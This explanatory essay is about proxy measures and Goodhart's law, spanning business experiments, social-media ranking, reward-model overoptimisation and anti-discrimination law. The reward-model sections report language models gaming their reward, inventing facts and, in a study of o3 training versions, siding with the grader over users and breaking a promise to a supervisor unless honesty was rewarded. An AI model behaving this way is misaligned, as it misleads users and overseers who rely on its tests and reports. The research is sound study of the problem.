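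The Riverside result is encouraging evidence for one kind of programme, but an evaluator in 1990 would not have known to stop at six quarters instead of three. The index also has a narrower margin of error than the nine-year experiment, but that extra precision is real only if the assumptions hold. Stijven and Gilbert call these assumptions very strong, because they require S to be a perfect surrogate, and suggest building an index from individual records and then testing it across many trials like any other surrogate. Athey and colleagues similarly propose a public library of indices for social programmes that have matched long-term results in several experiments. With enough entries, an evaluator could see how often a six-quarter index is wrong.

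### Unpaid bills at Meta

A financial risk team at Meta runs experiments on changes that affect the company's revenue minus bills that customers never pay. This figure, T, takes at least 60 days to settle, which is too slow for deciding whether to adopt a change. A model predicts T immediately, and this prediction is called S. The team tested this proxy by using proxymate, the framework described earlier, to compare S with T in 22 past experiments. Some experiments tested more than one change, giving 27 comparisons.

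Darmon and colleagues report that the model predicted individual outcomes too poorly to pass the precision checks, which they attribute to a few very large revenues and the long wait. It did much better on whole experiments. Predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in actual effects (R² = 0.82), and the slope of the line was 0.98, so a predicted effect twice as large went with an actual effect about twice as large. The arrhythmia trial showed the opposite pattern, since its proxy predicted which patients would die but not how the drugs would affect them.

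The predicted and actual effects had the same sign in 23 of the 27 comparisons, or 85%. With so few comparisons, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. The significance of this result also depends on how often the changes helped. If 20 of the 27 had raised revenue, always guessing "raised" would have been right 74% of the time. Some of the four disagreements may be due to noise in the settled figures. Mistakes about direction are also most likely when an effect is close to zero, where they usually cost the least.

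The proxy was worse at predicting the size of effects. The team left out each comparison in turn, fitted the line to the others and predicted the missing one. The average miss was 0.84, about twice the typical standard error of 0.41. Darmon and colleagues attribute the misses to noise in the settled figures, and they found no sign in their other checks that the relationship varied between experiments. But ordinary noise with a standard error of 0.41 would produce an average miss of only about 0.33, so either a few comparisons were much noisier than the rest or the line predicts less well than it appears to.

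Meta accepted the prediction as a guide to whether a change helps or hurts, but not to how much. Teams use its sign for simple decisions to go ahead or stop. When they need a range, they apply the correction for past gaps between proxy and target, and when they need a precise figure, they wait for the bills to settle. About 300 experiments a year now rely on the proxy, so if it gets the direction wrong 15% of the time, about 45 of them are affected. The exact numbers may be unreliable because Meta altered them for confidentiality, as it did in the scam case. The team can keep checking the error rate with little extra work, since every experiment's true result arrives two months later.

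## Proxies used as goals

Meta's risk team used its proxy to judge changes that people had already designed. The 27 past comparisons would be weaker evidence if Meta instead rewarded a system for finding changes that raise the proxy, because those changes might be unlike any in the comparisons. A proxy that a person or system tries to raise or lower is a proxy goal, and pursuing it can break the relation between S and T that made the proxy useful.

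In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The familiar version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here "target" means a goal that people set, not T. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

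*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The heart drugs illustrate one of them, since changing the proxy did not change the target in the way doctors expected. The other three explain how a proxy can pass every test on past data and fail once someone uses it as a goal.

### High scores contain large errors

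Random error does little harm in a label, but it matters when someone picks cases by their recorded scores. Suppose T averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and S equals T plus an independent error that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 10. If both follow a bell curve, the expected target at a given score is

E[T | S] = average of T + (S − average of S) × Var(T) ÷ (Var(T) + Var(e))

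The two variances are equal here, so half of any distance above the average is error:

| Cases chosen | Average score (S) | Average target (T) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Top 10% of scores | 74.8 | 62.4 | 12.4 |
| Top 1% | 87.7 | 68.8 | 18.8 |
| Top 0.1% | 97.6 | 73.8 | 23.8 |

Validation on randomly chosen cases would show no bias, yet the top-scoring 1% have true values that average almost 19 points below their scores. Selecting them still helps, because their true average is well above 50. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the same formula to show that, with errors like these, the expected value of the target always rises with the score. An organisation can also use the formula to shrink high scores to a realistic level.

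Noise can also create a disparity between groups. If two groups have the same target values and neither group's scores are biased on average, but the error has a standard deviation of 20 in one group and 10 in the other, members of the noisier group are about 16 times as likely to score above 90.

Errors that are usually small but occasionally huge are more dangerous. Suppose the error's standard deviation is only 5, but a recording fault adds 60 points to one case in 200. The correlation between S and T rises from 0.71 to 0.84. Cases that score 80 have an average target value of about 74, but cases that score above 95 average only about 52 because nearly all of them are faulty. A validation sample of 200 would contain no faulty cases more than a third of the time. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows more generally that S and T are negatively correlated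 among the highest scores if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme target values.

### Optimisation produces unfamiliar cases

Training a system to raise a score, unlike picking the highest scorers from existing cases, can produce cases that did not exist when analysts tested the proxy. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the data used to build a scoring model, the model may learn to keep raising the score as answers get longer. A system trained on those scores will then write far longer answers than anyone has checked.

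How soon optimising a proxy does harm depends on where the proxy's errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two faulty proxies in a small mathematical model where the true reward starts at 0.31. One proxy overrates rare, poor outputs. As optimisation against it strengthens, the true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The other proxy overrates a common output, and the true reward falls from the start, so even mild optimisation can do harm.

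An analyst can check for this problem by calculating the standardised mean difference between the new cases and the validation sample. A large difference means that the old validation doesn't cover the new cases, but a small difference doesn't prove that it does.

### People and models learn to raise the score

A proxy goal gives people a reason to distort the data, whereas patrols can distort crime records without anyone intending it. Suppose a health system ranks patients by their number of chronic conditions instead of their spending, and pays clinics more for patients with more conditions. Clinics then gain from recording every mild condition. If the average patient goes from four recorded conditions to five while blood test results stay the same, the extra condition probably reflects the payment. Some of the new diagnoses may be real illnesses that doctors had missed, so the health system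 needs to check them against blood tests or another measure that clinics can't easily influence. The original validation may have been correct when it was done, before clinics had anything to gain from recording more conditions.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent reading. Engagement is a proxy goal for showing people what they want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this proxy on Twitter (now X) by asking users directly.

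In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while the researchers separately collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets:

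| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so the proxy improved. But users' stated satisfaction rose only slightly overall and fell for political tweets, a drop that the overall rating alone would not have shown.

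What people say they want is also a proxy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's own ratings, anger and partisanship fell. But partisanship fell mainly because the new ranking removed tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Respondents were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating twenty tweets in a row is unlike ordinary scrolling.

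The study compared one version of the algorithm with a simple alternative at one time. It is good evidence that engagement and stated wishes differ, but it can't show whether stronger optimisation would widen the gap or whether the algorithm has lasting effects on users. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

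A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some kinds of engagement are worse proxies than others. It compared the values that 715 US users said they held with those expressed in their feeds in late 2024. The values in posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their own (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted tended not to (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

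People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Replies matched them much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The algorithm could therefore show people more of what they argue with, which would prompt more replies. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

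### Reward models

Developers of language models also use a proxy goal. They want answers that people would judge to be good, but people can't rate the millions of answers a model produces in training. So reviewers compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Here T is the quality of an answer as people would judge it, and S is the reward model's score.

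Developers can optimise against this score in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers measure the strength of either method with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written K here, which is zero if the probabilities of different answers haven't changed and grows as they move away from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling,

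K = ln(n) − (n − 1) ÷ n

Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, made the early measurement of what happens as K grows. Human ratings were too expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human reviewers. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the large one. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, this formula fitted the large model's scores well:

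gain = a × √K − b × K

where a and b depend on the small reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, for example, the gain is 0.61 standard deviations with 4 answers, peaks at 0.83 with about 43, and is down to 0.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully on 60,000, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

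Ordinary random error can't explain the fall, because with such errors the target would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their study is seriously limited, as they acknowledge, because the reference was also a model and the experiment could not detect that model's errors. People judging the answers might have seen quality fall earlier, later or not at all.

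### Measurements since 2022

The fall is not inevitable, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, again with a language model as the judge.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a plateau instead. They trained small language models against reward models and used two larger reward models as the reference. They then calculated how much of the improvement in the proxy had no counterpart in the reference:

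unsupported share = 1 − (gain in reference score ÷ gain in proxy score)

By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, but the reference score had levelled off without falling much. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty on K that kept the language models close to their starting point. Most of Gao and colleagues' experiments had no such penalty.

An average can stay flat while a model's behaviour gets worse. Wang and colleagues asked their language models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. They trained the models on scores from one of two reward models, neither of which could check facts. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and language models trained with it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% to 95% before training. The other gave higher scores to advice on how to look things up. Language models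 trained with it invented details much less often, but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, and one model's correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) compared a proxy reward with whether a model's answers to legal questions were correct. Early in training, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. In a larger test on 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong after training and 4 went from wrong to right. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Errors in a reference model can't explain the loss of accuracy.

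Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how far developers can optimise with a given amount of human feedback. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and log(number of comparisons))

The formula fitted the results well in experiments that trained the reward model on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. It implies that 500 times as much data raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%, and that developers should increase K no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But the reference was again a model, and the experiments chose among or reweighted existing answers without training a language model on the scores.

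The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human judgements also slows reward hacking, but that each round helps less than the last.

### Models that follow their grader

A language model could also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to serve users and one that aims for a high score will behave the same way, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

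Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models followed the grader's preferences or users' preferences by changing what the models believed about them. The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. A model that switches style whenever the grader's supposed preference switches is following the grader. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The versions changed much less when the documents set users against the company's leadership.

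The researchers then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke promise when grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't cause its dishonesty. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its good behaviour in a test would therefore be poor evidence of how it behaves when it expects a different grader.

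This is strong evidence about one training run but weaker evidence about other models. Most of the tasks were short, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and another company's Kimi K2.5 after training by outside researchers had taught both to cheat on coding tests. On most tasks, both sided with the grader more than their original versions did, by a wide margin for gpt-oss-120b and a smaller one for Kimi K2.5.

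### Repeating the validation during optimisation

Testing a proxy goal requires new measurements of T at several strengths of optimisation, starting with none. Measuring T only at the start and the end can miss a peak in between, and a high correlation at the start doesn't show where the peak will be.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show how to forecast the beginning of the curve. They collect several human ratings of each item and estimate

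gain ≈ a × √K + b × K

Here a depends on how closely S and T move together, and b depends on the quality of items with unusual scores. A negative b is a sign that the gain will start to level off. On held-out items, a forecast using both a and b was more accurate than one using a alone. However, the forecast was tested only up to K = 0.10, and picking the better of just two answers already gives K = 0.19. In a test that involved training a language model, the gain was about half the idealised figure. The method can help a developer decide whether to begin, but not when to stop.

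As with the retrained health-spending model, at least one outside measure must be kept out of training. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the proxy score with the reference score for a random share of answers and subtracting a penalty when the proxy score had been much too high. Checking 20% of answers with small penalties worked better than checking 2% with penalties ten times as large. Because the language model was now learning from the reference score, the researchers used separate judges to evaluate the result.

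The outside measure should also cover specific failures. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots whose overall success rate rose while one failure became more common. Some measurements should come from ordinary use, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Finally, the organisation should write down a stopping rule before optimisation begins. Suppose a developer saves a language model at four points in training, and at each one asks people to compare 400 of its answers with the original model's:

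| Point in training | Reward model's score | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% (by definition) |
| 1 | 0.6 | 58% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 63% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 62% |
| 4 | 1.9 | 55% |

The rule might be to stop after two points in a row without a new best result and return to the best version so far. The developer would then stop at point 4 and use the version from point 2. Without a rule, someone could reasonably dismiss the drop at point 3 as noise, because the margin of error for the difference between two points is about 7 percentage points. The drop from 63% to 55% is larger than that margin and harder to dismiss. The 63% is probably slightly too high, since the best of several noisy results is likely to have benefited from chance. The developer should compare that version with the original again, on new answers, before quoting a figure.

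## What the law asks users of a proxy to show

Most of the tests described so far are voluntary. But an employer whose selection method excludes one group more than another may have to prove in court that the method measures something the job requires. In the United States this duty comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In three cases from the 1970s, all involving simple proxies, the Supreme Court worked out what employers must prove.

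### Griggs v. Duke Power (1971)

Until 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the labour department, where every job paid less than any job elsewhere in the plant. When Title VII took effect, the company opened its other departments to Black workers but required a high school diploma. New recruits also had to pass two general aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34% of White men and 12% of Black men had finished high school.

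Here T was the ability to do the job, and S was a diploma or a test score. The company had never studied how the two were related. Employees hired before the requirements took effect, who had no diploma and had not taken the tests, were doing their jobs well and being promoted, which suggested that S was unnecessary.

The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black workers. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, quotes the Court's description of such requirements as "built-in headwinds" that are "unrelated to measuring job capability". Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, to distinguish it from disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating people differently because of their group.

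### Albemarle Paper v. Moody (1975)

Albemarle, another North Carolina employer, did have a validation study. Four months before the trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at its paper mill and designed the study. The mill's staff then compared the test scores of 105 workers with rankings by the workers' supervisors.

The supervisors didn't know the test scores, which removed one way for the two measures to share an error. But they were told only to judge who did "a better job". The Court objected that nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had used, or whether they had all used the same ones. Cronbach and Meehl had given the same warning about psychiatrists' ratings.

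The workers in the study also differed from the applicants the mill used the tests to choose among. Most of the workers were experienced people in senior jobs, and only four were Black, while the applicants were inexperienced and many were Black. Finally, the results were inconsistent, since in some groups of jobs one version of a test predicted the rankings and a supposedly interchangeable version did not. Each of the study's ten groups had about ten people, so a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.6 to be statistically significant. Even a useful test would have produced patchy results with so few people, and a useless one could have produced them too.

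The Court also said that even if the employer proves a test is relevant, a worker can still win by showing that another method would serve the employer's purpose with less effect on the excluded group.

### Dothard v. Rawlinson (1977)

Alabama turned down Dianne Rawlinson for a job as a prison guard because she weighed less than 120 pounds. The state also required guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall. Together, the two rules excluded about 41% of American women and very few men.

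Alabama argued that height and weight indicated strength. It had no evidence of how much strength a guard needed or how well height and weight predicted it. The Court replied that if strength mattered, the state could test it directly. (Rawlinson lost on another point, because the Court let Alabama reserve some jobs in men's maximum-security prisons for men.)

The Court accepted figures for the national population instead of figures for Alabama's applicants because people who know they are too short may not apply. If most of them do not apply, selection rates among actual applicants can look nearly equal.

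Even when a test measures strength directly, an employer needs evidence that the test is related to the job. Burrows, who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, describes a 2021 settlement with a trucking company. The company had rejected women solely because of a strength test, without evidence that the test was related to the job, although many of the women had already worked successfully as drivers.

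### The Uniform Guidelines of 1978

After these cases, four federal agencies agreed on a standard, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Agencies generally treat a failure to meet the Guidelines' four-fifths rule as evidence of adverse impact. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also lists height and weight requirements and bans on applicants with arrest records among the criteria that courts or agencies have held not to be job-related.

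An employer whose method has an adverse impact can defend it in three ways:

| Type of validity | What the employer shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict a measure of job performance | Needs enough employees and a fair measure of performance |
| Content | The test is a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist | Unsuitable for broad traits such as intelligence or leadership |
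| Construct | The test measures a trait, and that trait matters in the job | Usually needs a series of studies |

For criterion-related validity, the relationship between scores and performance should ordinarily be statistically significant at the 5% level. A large employer can meet this standard with a weak relationship. With 400 employees, a correlation of 0.10 is enough, though the score then explains only 1% of the variation in performance. Under the Guidelines, employers should therefore also consider how strong the relationship is and how much adverse impact the method has.

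Under other provisions, employers should check supervisors' ratings for bias. Where they have enough data, they should also investigate whether one group gets lower scores without doing the job any worse, which is a test for differential error. A vendor's reputation, advertising or testimonials don't count as evidence of validity. Showing that a hiring model agrees with past recruiters wouldn't be enough either, because the measure of performance has to reflect important parts of the work.

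### The federal retreat since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The news site K-12 Dive reports that the EEOC halted its investigations of such claims and, on June 4, 2026, adopted an enforcement plan that follows the order.

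Five days later the Justice Department published a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) reports that the department called the validation process in the Uniform Guidelines "incomprehensible" and far beyond anything Title VII requires. The opinion would change what each side has to show, as Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, explains:

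| Question | Title VII, as courts have applied it | Justice Department's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does the practice cause the disparity? | The worker must show that a particular practice does | The worker must also rule out outside factors and other practices |
| Is the practice relevant to the job? | The employer must prove that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Courts should presume that it is, unless it is irrational or arbitrary |
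| Is there a less discriminatory alternative? | The worker can win by showing one that the employer refuses to adopt | The alternative must serve the employer's purpose equally well |

The middle row matters most for proxies. The department would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related, and only practices with "no plausible" relation to the job could create liability. Alabama might have won under that standard, since it is plausible that taller and heavier people are stronger. Extra heartbeats would also have met a plausibility standard as a surrogate.

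The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. Workers and state agencies can still sue. Congress wrote the disparate-impact framework into Title VII in 1991, after a 1989 Supreme Court decision made it easier for employers to defend their practices.

The status of the Uniform Guidelines is less clear. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes plans to rescind them in two parts. A final rule due in November 2026 would remove the validation standards, effective January 2027, and a separate proposal with public comment would remove the duty to keep records of validation and of selection by race and sex. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 on December 8 to rescind the selection standards.

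That report needs confirmation. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) covers a commission meeting on the same day but mentions only a vote on a different rule. An employer should look for a published final rule and its effective date before treating the standards as rescinded. The EEOC has said that rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

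National Law Review notes that rescission would remove the accepted method of proving that a test is job-related while leaving employers liable if they can't prove it. Courts may keep using the same principles, because these also rest on earlier Supreme Court decisions and decades of research on testing, so a company that throws away its validation studies could lose its best defence.

Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reports that the EEOC also voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal history, one of the proxies discussed earlier. Under Title VII, employers who reject people because of an arrest still face the question of whether the arrest is evidence of how the person would do the job.

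### Arguments over disparate-impact liability

Critics mainly object that the threat of a lawsuit pushes employers to take race into account. The Justice Department wrote that this threat can even "coerce" them to do so, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. Suppose 100 of 200 White applicants pass a test (50%) and 35 of 100 Black applicants do (35%). The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.70, below the four-fifths threshold. Passing five more Black applicants would raise the ratio to 0.80 and cost the employer far less than a validation study.

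New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after White candidates did better than Black candidates. The city said it feared a lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a case.

Unequal pass rates can also reflect unequal schooling, which an employer did not cause. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Justice Department sets stage for end of racial hiring quotas* objects that employers must both find objective measures and make sure that the people who pass match the general population.

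Burrows notes that Title VII forbids only unjustified disparate impact, so an employer may use a demanding test if it is job-related and no less discriminatory alternative would do. She also argues that liability for disparate impact is one of the few legal incentives to check whether hiring software predicts job performance at all. Without it, workers would have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate, which is difficult even when its history suggests it did. Duke Power openly segregated its workforce until Title VII took effect, yet the lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind its tests.

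The critics' argument is more convincing against numerical thresholds than against the demand for evidence. An employer with a properly validated test doesn't need to adjust its pass rates. But a company with 30 employees can't run a convincing study of its own, so adjusting the rates may be its cheapest protection. The Guidelines partly solve this by letting employers rely on validation studies from elsewhere if the jobs are similar enough. Vendors can run such studies better than most of their customers because they see data from many employers.

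### Reporting selection rates and validating a score

In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, responded to the federal retreat. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* maintains that unjustified disparate impact remains unlawful and that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite the statutes. The guidance creates no new duties, but enforcement in those states will probably continue.

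Some places have added rules for automated tools, though these often require less than validation. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year. The auditor calculates either selection rates or the rates at which people score above the median, by sex and by race, and the employer publishes a summary, but the law does not require evidence that the tool predicts job performance.

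California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias, how well it tested and how it responded to the results. The regulations encourage testing but do not strictly require it. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that state lawmakers are considering bills that would explicitly require testing, while the Stanford study of hiring tools has drawn more attention to the issue.

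According to NPR, the EEOC voted on December 8 to end a rule that required large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers in each job category every year. The rule didn't require selection rates or validation. Investigators used the figures to help decide where to look, but the figures don't show who applied or why the employer rejected some applicants. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies had misused the data to favour some groups, and that the agency can still subpoena figures when it investigates. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that it would make discrimination harder to prove.

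### The European Union's AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act comes closer to requiring an explanation of what a proxy stands for. It applies to providers that train "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, university admissions, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. A provider must state its assumptions about what its data "are supposed to measure and represent", much like the written claim described earlier. For a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, the provider would have to write down that it uses a caseworker's judgement that an application is "investigation-worthy" as a proxy for the application being incorrect.

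Providers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to correct them, and identify gaps in the data. In exceptional cases they may process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Some auditors might then not have to infer ethnicity from names and addresses.

However, Article 10 does not explicitly require a provider to check its assumptions against an external measurement. A provider could state that arrests represent crime, find that its arrest data are complete and accurately recorded, and still know nothing about the offences that police missed.

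The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above. Providers can confirm the date in the current consolidated text of the Act.

### Indirect discrimination in Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination in services as well as employment. An organisation discriminates indirectly if it uses a neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and cannot show that the criterion is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

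A claimant doesn't have to explain why the criterion disadvantages the group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test before they could be promoted. The pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was about 40% of the rate for White candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants needed to show only that the test caused the disadvantage. This rule suits complex models, whose developers may themselves be unable to say which combination of inputs produces a disparity.

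The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, has recently examined proxies in job advertising. *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, an Open Data Institute event page, describes the regulator's work with LinkedIn on tools that let employers choose who sees an advertisement. Details such as a person's current employer, education or online groups can stand in for protected characteristics, so the tools could steer women towards care or administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones, even if no employer intended it.

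The regulator has made recommendations for platforms that offer these tools, and its work with LinkedIn covers transparency, ways to report problems and fairness testing. Targeted advertising is hard to audit from an employer's own records because people who never see an advertisement don't become applicants. As in Alabama, selection rates among applicants could look fair. A useful test therefore has to compare the people who saw the advertisement with the people who were qualified for the job.
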